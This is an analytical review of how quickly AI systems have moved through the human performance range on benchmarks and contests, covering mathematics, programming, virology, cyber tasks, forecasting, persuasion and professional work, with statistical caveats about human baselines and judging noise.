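The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the forecast, but this leaves out any uncertainty about the top performers' level. That uncertainty is large. The margin of error on the medallist's score alone runs from 68% to 99%. On a test with a slope of 2, those two scores are

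$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.68}{0.32}\right) \approx 1.9$$

units apart, which is more than two years of progress at the line's pace. With a slope of 1 the distance doubles, and becomes nearly as wide as the whole range from average human to top performer. The published interval of ten months is far too narrow.

The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), moves the medallist's score down to domain expert and the MMLU estimate from domain expert to the best high-school students. The top-performer level keeps its GeoBench score and gains the best human's 94.4% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, so it still rests on two scores.

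### When the average human outranks the expert

Before fitting the scale, the lab removed eight of the 38 tests because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI. The eight include ARC-AGI, WinoGrande and VPCT, a test of simple visual physics on which three volunteers got everything right. With all eight included, the average human ranks above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

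This absurd result comes largely from who took which tests. Average people took the puzzles that were hard for AI and did well, which counts as great capability under the formula. Experts mostly took GPQA and other tests that are hard for everyone. To check this, the lab assumed that experts and skilled generalists would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then ranked above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high. The lab thinks missing data also explains the rest of the problem, because average people have taken very few hard tests.

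More data would fix the ranking among people but not the comparison with AI. Every slope in the formula is positive, so higher capability must mean a higher expected score on every test. If an ordinary person beats a model on VPCT and loses to it on GPQA, placing the person either above or below the model contradicts one of the results. Removing the eight tests hides the contradiction by limiting the scale to technical and scientific questions, where people and AI find roughly the same things hard, so the dates apply only to those questions.

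A reader objected that the claims can't be true, since average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that an expert-level score doesn't mean a model can replace an expert, because real work involves ambiguity, other people and long projects, which the tests leave out. Domenech added that real experts took these tests, in limited time, and did worse than the leading models. That is a fair defence of the GPQA scores, but not of the MMLU estimate. Domenech also concedes most of the objection, since "domain expert" in this reply means an expert's accuracy on short questions with known answers.

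### FrontierMath and the models of 2026

When the lab published its scale, it considered elite individual performance out of reach for now, and named FrontierMath as one of the two hardest tests. FrontierMath originally had 350 problems in four tiers. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), many of the problems could take a specialist hours or days, and a wrong final answer gets no marks.

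Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that produced the human scores. About forty people, some exceptional undergraduates and others specialists, competed in eight teams. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems from the lower three tiers, with internet access but no AI tools. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems, or 22%, each of which at least one team had also solved. The teams together solved 35%, which the lab entered as the score for a committee of experts.

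Epoch AI thought the average team's score was too low a baseline, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. It thought the combined score was too high, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full test. Adjusting for that raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which got 19% on the full test, so it probably overstates the human scores too. Epoch AI settled on a baseline of 30–50% and expected AI to pass it clearly by the end of 2025.

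An audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in the lower three tiers. If the same share of the competition's 23 problems were faulty and nobody got marks for them, the teams solved eight of about 13 sound problems, or 61%. The competition's problems may have had fewer errors than average, but 61% is a safer figure than 35% to compare with scores on the corrected test.

In under two years, models went from almost no correct answers on the test to well beyond what forty strong mathematicians managed together in an afternoon. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), every model scored below 2% when the test launched in November 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved about 88% of the hardest tier on the corrected version of June 2026. The teams never saw problems from that tier. Epoch AI's *AI in math* has since reported that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks.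 More time would have helped the people, who spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each.

These results roughly agree with the line's date for the committee of experts, but they suggest that October 2027 is too late for mathematics with checkable answers. It is hard to say how much too late, because no leading mathematician has a score on FrontierMath. The Rosetta Stone team had warned that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet done well on them. If the method overestimated FrontierMath's difficulty, it also overestimated the level of the committee that solved 35% of the test.

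The lab's follow-up, from the end of August 2026, replaces the single capability with four and lets each test draw on them in different proportions. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It also corrects for guessing, and predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does. Three of the four have forecasts:

| Skill | Tests that mainly define it | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
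|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long tasks done independently | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average humans, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |

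The fourth is skill at older question-answering tests, which nobody has run on recent models. Two levels now replace the single date of October 2027, one that AI has already passed and one that it may not reach until 2028.

The claim about science is less impressive than it sounds. Every model since 2023 counts as above all the human groups, including models that nobody would call better scientists than people with doctorates. The lab explains that the tests reward broad recall. On one set of chemistry questions, for example, specialists scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The top human performers have no science scores, so their position on the science scale depends on the lab's assumptions about how human groups rank.

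The new forecasts are also fragile. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test have a score, and the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with that assumption, four of its ten runs produced a different result, in which models still do worse than average people at abstract puzzles but will soon pass every human group at long tasks.

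### Cyber tasks graded by experience

The UK AI Security Institute grades tasks by the experience a person would need. In its computer-security tests, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The four levels are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience and an expert typically has more than ten, though the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the figure for experts as "up to 10 years".

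| Level | Human experience | Results with dates |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Under 1 year | Under 9% success in late 2023, about 50% in 2025 |
| Expert | Typically over 10 years | No success before April 2025, 73% by spring 2026 |

The UK AI Security Institute gives no comparable dates for the other two levels. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved the 73% when the institute tested it with a budget of 50 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Models tested on the apprentice tasks had 2.5 million, so the larger budget may explain some of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results. Even so, AI went from failing most tasks for beginners to completing most tasks for veterans in about two and a half years, while a person needs at least nine years to gain the experience that separates those levels.

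The institute set the levels by judging how much experience each task requires, not by measuring human performance. It does not report how often people with ten years' experience complete the expert-level tasks, so a typical expert could score above or below 73%. This method also assumes that the same tasks are hard for AI and for people, which the ARC puzzles show isn't always true.

The tasks don't extend to the level of the best people in the field either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of narrow tasks and estimates how long each takes an expert. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, even with the smaller budget. The institute also has two harder challenges, simulated company networks that each require a long sequence of steps. A newer version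 of Mythos Preview broke through in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other. Neither network had active defenders, and the model started with access to both.

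## Contests and exams that rank AI among people

Many of the human scores behind these combined scales are averages. An AI system's rank among dozens or hundreds of people who took the same exam or entered the same contest shows where it stands in the human range, which an average can't. On a test of practical virology, for example, experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, but about 6% of the experts did better than o3. If the experts had all scored between 20% and 24%, o3 would have been far ahead of everyone, even if their average was the same.

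Like any percentile, though, a rank depends on who else takes part.

### Virology

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built as part of its work on preventing pandemics. Each question presents a problem from a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists contributed over 500 questions from their own work, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322.

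SecureBio gave virologists only questions in areas they had named as their own expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. It ranked the models against them on matching questions. The answer key reflects what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio thinks individual experts often miss that consensus, while models have learned it from their training text.

One forum commenter converted the models' percentiles into standard deviations, which assumes that ability among experts follows a bell curve. If a model beats a share $p$ of the experts, its distance from the median expert is

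$$z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. About 94% of the distribution lies below 1.55, so o3, at the 94th percentile, is 1.55 SDs above the median expert. GPT-4 Turbo, at the 43rd, is 0.18 below.

| Model | Released | Score | Percentile among experts | SDs from the median expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
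| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below 52.0% | 100th | At least about 2.2 |

The commenter fitted a line through the first six models and found a gain of 0.90 SDs a year. The arithmetic is right, but the commenter dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, and OpenAI released it in November 2023. With the correct date, the same fit gives 1.14 SDs a year.

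The last row comes from SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A pre-release version scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. A 100th percentile can't be converted to a finite number of SDs, so adding Gemini to the line requires assuming a panel size. The published percentiles all fit a panel of about 36 people, in which case o3's 94th percentile would mean it beat 34 of them. Placing Gemini halfway between beating 35 and beating all 36 gives 98.6%, or 2.2 SDs. The line through all seven models then rises by 1.05 SDs a year, or by more if Gemini's true lead is larger.

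These slopes are imprecise, but about one SD a year is a fair summary. Between the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the score rose by only 1.8 points, but the percentile rose by 14, which is about five experts. o3 then scored 8.4 points higher than o1 but passed only two more experts. o3 outscored 94% of the 36 experts, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 81% to 99%, or 0.9 to 2.5 SDs. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* also gives slightly different percentiles, including 67th for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

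The commenter also predicted a model 6 SDs above the median expert around 2030. In a normal distribution, about one person in a billion is that far above the median, and there are far fewer than a billion virologists. In a hypothetical profession of 100,000 people, the best would be about 4.3 SDs above the median, a level the corrected line would reach in late 2027. But this test couldn't confirm that, because models have already beaten the whole panel. SecureBio has also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagree with the answer key, and it is no longer obvious that the key is right.

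The test has no novice score, and one would be as uninformative as it is on GPQA Diamond because of how SecureBio chose the questions. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that the best model score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. This suggests that models were near or below the bottom of the experts' range in late 2022.

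### Competitive programming

In a programming contest, entrants write short programs that solve mathematical puzzles, and a computer checks the programs. The website Codeforces hosts such contests and gives its users ratings similar to Elo ratings. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated ratings for the company's models by simulating contests held after the models' training data ended.

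| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile | SDs from the median user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.23 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.31 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.23 |
| o1-ioi, o1 with extra training and a method for choosing answers | 2214 | 98th | 2.05 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.88 |

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, nine months before OpenAI published these results. A gain of 4.1 SDs in that time is roughly five times the pace in virology, though the ratio is inexact because the two populations differ. Answers to programming problems can be checked automatically, so a developer can generate as many practice problems as it needs, and OpenAI attributes most of the gain to this kind of training.

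Tests by other researchers gave lower ratings. *CodeElo* (2025) put o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, at 1578. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rated models separately in each class of contest and found lower ratings in harder ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high setting, was rated 2235 in educational rounds but 1840 in rounds that combine the two strongest divisions. DeepSeek R1 fell from 1522 in an easier division to 1055 in a harder one. If the ratings measured one underlying strength, they would be about the same in every class. Because they differ, a model's percentile on Codeforces depends partly on which contests the tester picks.

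Live contests have since provided better evidence. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, placing it at the 49th percentile. A year later, an OpenAI researcher said that the company's new system had finished behind only five of 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, enough to have won.

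In 2026 AI outscored every school student at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a specialised version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 points. The top contestant scored 498.27.

The best adult programmers compete at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. In 2025 an OpenAI model came second to Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic division, where entrants look for the best approximate solution to a problem with no exact answer. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, reports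 that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later beat 804 people in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest.

In mid-2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the finals. In the algorithm division its system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the runner-up. A member of OpenAI's team said the system couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

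General-purpose models therefore went from the 11th percentile on Codeforces to beating the world's best in about two years. The period is longer if specialised systems are included, because DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 had already reached the 85th percentile in December 2023 by generating up to a million candidate programs for each problem.

### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved four of the six and reached the silver-medal level, but it took two to three days, while students are allowed nine hours.

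Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The organisers confirmed only Google's score, and Dawn (2025) reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said graders found most of Google's solutions easy to follow. The software developer Simon Willison quotes DeepMind's chief executive as saying that the company was part of the first group to have its results officially graded. About a tenth of the students won gold medals that year, and five had perfect scores, so the best contestants outscored both systems.

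Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known as RedNote in English, got a perfect score in July 2026. The Standard reports that Huawei claimed one too. Xiaohongshu said that it had received the problems after the students' exam, worked within a time limit and submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. Grading by the organisers is stronger evidence than a company marking its own work, but the account of the grading comes from Xiaohongshu. An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to four models from American and Chinese companies and said that all four got full marks, but their solutions were not officially graded.

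Seven of the 666 students also scored 42, the maximum, so the models at best tied with the top seven.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is harder to score, because each question resolves only once and luck matters. Most contests use something like the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

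$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, could predict, 300 days ahead, which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

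ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with the public and with superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench's leaderboard in late 2024, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026.

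The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably already matched superforecasters' accuracy on the test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored so close to them that chance would produce a gap that large about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

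Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. *Not So Fast* also points out that half of the test's questions come from prediction platforms, where entrants can see the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

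*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how much the entrants improved on the prices they had been shown. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The tie between them on these questions is weak evidence about forecasting skill, because an entrant could match both by copying the price.

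Metaculus has compared a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best bots. The Pros led in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on a score that compares forecasts on the same questions. The second lead could be due to chance, but the gap wasn't closing. As of May 2026, the Pros were still ahead of individual bots, and a straight-line projection of the bots' results had them catching up around June 2027. That projection is for general-purpose models given a single prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts specialised systems, which add repeated searches and combine several models, about six months ahead.

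Specialised AI systems did well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to anyone. A system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the summer season, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes strong results in these tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

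Luck could explain much of a single season's result. If half of the serious entrants were AI systems exactly as good as the human ones, AI would take the top two places about a quarter of the time. Together with ForecastBench, the Cup is good evidence that AI has caught up with the best individuals on ordinary questions, but only weak evidence that it has passed them. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts thought AI still did worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

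### Entry and exit dates

| Skill | Entry, or lowest human level on record | Exit, or highest human level on record | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | November 2023, 43rd percentile of experts | February 2026, above every expert on the panel | 2.3 |
| Competitive programming, general-purpose models | May 2024, 11th percentile of Codeforces users | Mid-2026, beat the 12 AtCoder finalists | About 2 |
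| Olympiad mathematics | July 2024, silver medal | July 2026, level with the best seven students | 2 |
| Forecasting | Between late 2024 and October 2025, above the median member of the public | Mid-2026, about level with superforecasters | Under 2 |

Only the programming entry starts near novice level. The others start in the middle of the human range or higher, so the similar durations cover different parts of the range. The durations also aren't independent, because models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024 and improved several of these skills at once, although Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist before then.

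### Entrants far from novices

A contest can leave out much of the human range, as the IMO does. If its contestants are the best one in 10,000 students and ability follows a bell curve, the weakest contestant is 3.7 standard deviations above the average student, and the best of 100 million students is about 5.6 above. The contestants then span only a third of the distance between the average student and the best one. A two-year passage through the contest's upper half is therefore weak evidence of how long AI spent below it, and no evidence of the distance to the best adult mathematicians, since contestants must be under 20.

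Casual entrants make it easy to rank high in an open contest. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot that Metaculus ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd, below the median, among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Most of the other 1,076 answered too few questions to score well, however skilled they were.

### Time limits and parallel attempts

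Time limits favour fast entrants, and AI is usually much faster than people. The AtCoder algorithm final lasted seven hours, and the finalists might have solved more problems in a week. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score in the heuristic division. A win under a time limit therefore shows that AI can do more than the best person in the time allowed, which may be what an employer cares about, but not that AI can solve problems the best person can't.

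AI systems also make many attempts at once. If one attempt solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An AI system's rank in a contest can depend on how many answers the rules let it submit. A system that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in 10,000, but it then has to pick out the right answer. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs per problem and could submit 50. Choosing the 50 at random would have earned about 156 points, while its selection method earned 213, a middling score among contestants. When OpenAI later lifted the limit and submitted all 10,000, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

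Ginsburg's results show that extra attempts can matter as much as training. On the 2025 IOI problems, a smaller Nemotron model went from 130 points to 291 with extra training, and to 468 when it could also generate, test and revise many solutions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares making many attempts to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution. The extra attempts matter to someone who wants to know what one run of an affordable model can do, but they don't affect the date when a machine first passes people.

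### Results that companies announce

Most of the results above come from the companies that built the systems. OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder event that it won, though the public could watch the match and its scores. At the IMO, even an official grade covers only the written proofs. Dolinar said that the organisers couldn't validate the methods behind the 2025 results, including how much computing power the companies used.

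*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that there were no formal rules for AI entries that year, and that a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. A company can enter privately and stay silent if its model does badly. This shortens the recorded crossing times, because the early failures that would date AI's entry into the range often go unreported, while a victory over the best human is reported within days.

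## Skills judged by people: writing, persuasion, research ideas and professional documents

Legal memos, fundraising appeals and ideas for experiments can't be scored exactly, so researchers rely on people's judgment. In a blind comparison, a judge sees two pieces of work without knowing who produced them and picks the better one. In expert grading, a specialist marks a single piece of work, as a reviewer does for a scientific conference. To measure persuasion, researchers ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and compare the answers.

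### What disagreement among judges does to the dates

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, gives an idea of how much judges disagree. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experienced professionals to compare AI's work with a human professional's. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. Suppose that there are no ties, that one piece of work is truly better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability $q$. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

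$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.82$$

With graders like these, an AI system whose work is always worse than a professional's still wins 18% of comparisons, and one whose work is always better wins only 82%. These errors make AI appear to enter the human range earlier, and leave it later, than it really does. Even a system that was always better would not reach a 90% win rate unless several graders voted on each pair. The majority vote is right 92% of the time with three such graders and 96% with five.

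Graders are more reliable on some pairs than on others. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, below the 18% minimum expected if graders were equally reliable on every pair, so they must agree more often when one piece is obviously worse. They must then agree less than 71% of the time on close pairs, which determine when AI has caught up. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-rate work on which GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of these second ratings favored the model's version.

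Scientific reviewers are no more consistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If the committees had chosen that many at random, three quarters of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time, so the actual reviews removed only about a third of the inconsistency of random selection.

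### Persuasion

According to the review of past work in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and couldn't match professional debaters. More recent trials suggested that AI was at least as persuasive as online crowd workers. None of this work tested recent models against highly skilled people with a strong incentive to win.

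Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group discussed a neutral topic. The score is the difference between the average rating after a persuasive conversation and the average in the control group.

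The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to debating champions. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

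| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

On this scale, a coached champion is 5 points above an untrained crowd worker, and AI is 4 points above the champion. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

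The top of the human range is still hard to locate, because one conversation is a very noisy measurement. The published margins of error imply that final opinions vary by about 18 points for reasons other than who did the persuading. A debater's average over 18 conversations is therefore uncertain by about 4 points, which is nearly the whole gap between crowd worker and champion. These data are too noisy to identify the best human persuader, but they do rule out a hidden group of people who beat AI. Of 318 individual estimates, three were significantly above AI's average by the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about 16.

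Much of AI's lead comes from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, give or take 1.7). AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across all groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

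In open typed conversation, AI has clearly passed the human range of persuasion. After accounting for the length of its replies, though, it was about level with the best people tested. Nobody has run the experiment with speech, where a canvasser's tone and presence would matter and a 294-word reply would take two minutes to say.

The results also depend on when opinions are measured. After five to ten months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who measured only lasting changes of opinion would have found a human range too narrow to detect, with AI 1.5 points above it.

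The follow-up took place in September 2026, so the first conversations date from about November 2025. AI had therefore passed elite debaters in typed conversation by then. The date it entered the human range is unknown, because even the early systems in the review already matched the average person.

### Professional documents

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list, and in another, a supervisor at a detective agency writes up an insurance case. For the main results, graders from each task's occupation compared AI's work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, spending over an hour on each comparison.

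| Model | Date | Wins or ties against a professional | Distance from the median professional, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | −1.15 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | −0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | By September 2025 | 47.6% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | 74% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.03 |

The last column uses the same conversion as the virology percentiles, treating the share of comparisons that AI didn't lose as the share of professionals it outperforms. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable. Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as work that graders rate better than the human's, so the figures for GPT-4o and o3 may leave out ties that the later ones include. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) splits GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties, so even without the ties, that model beat professionals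 more often than it lost to them. The latest figure comes from *Introducing GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's release announcement.

AI thus passed the median professional between September 2025 and February 2026. Margondai and colleagues, who had only the 2025 results, thought the trend on GDPval was sound but that human experts were still ahead.

The chart shows neither end of the human range. Nobody has tested novices on the tasks, but a person with no training in an occupation might well do worse than GPT-4o's 12.5%. If so, AI was within the human range by May 2024. At the top end, the best of 100,000 professionals would win more than 99.99% of comparisons, but graders who agree 71% of the time can't confirm a rate that high. Brand and Burnham add that some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's version.

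The latest scores seem to be approaching such a limit. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, and the Pro versions of both models, which OpenAI sells as stronger, scored slightly lower than the standard ones. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't list GDPval. They include other tests of professional work, but no human scores for comparison. On one of these tests, AutomationBench, Astra scores 41.4% and its predecessor 18.1%.

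GDPval may also overstate AI's ability. Its instructions include everything the professional needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Brand and Burnham point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how far graders judged the work as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features.

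Appearance affects how people judge the work. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results largely because of its layout and slides, while GPT-5 was better on plain text. A longer prompt that made GPT-5 check its formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

### Writing

In the 2025 results, every model had low win rates on text-only tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) attributes the difference from other tasks to formatting. PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files make up over 80% of the work in GDPval, so a model can reach a high overall score while lagging far behind people at prose. The comparison is imperfect because the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides.

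In 2026, two researchers who reviewed AI-written research papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a similar complaint. They called the writing dense and hard to follow, and gave it clarity scores of 1 and 2 out of 4.

On this evidence, AI was still below the median professional at expository prose in late 2025 and had not obviously caught up by mid-2026. But two reviewers are a very small sample, and no later result is comparable to the one from GDPval. For fiction and poetry, the top of the human range isn't defined, because readers disagree about who the best living writer is.

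Writing quality also differs from effectiveness. In the persuasion experiments, participants rated AI's arguments as stronger than the canvassers' and enjoyed talking to AI more. A conference reviewer who has to find the main point in twenty pages wants something different from a person chatting about policy for 15 minutes, so AI could be past the human range for one and in the middle of it for the other.

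### Research

AI systems have written papers that passed blind peer review. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Another company, Intology, reported a paper accepted at ACL, a major conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Acceptances like these are weak evidence because reviewers are so inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers can also announce their successes without disclosing their failures, as they can with contests. If a poor paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

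Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and full internet access to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

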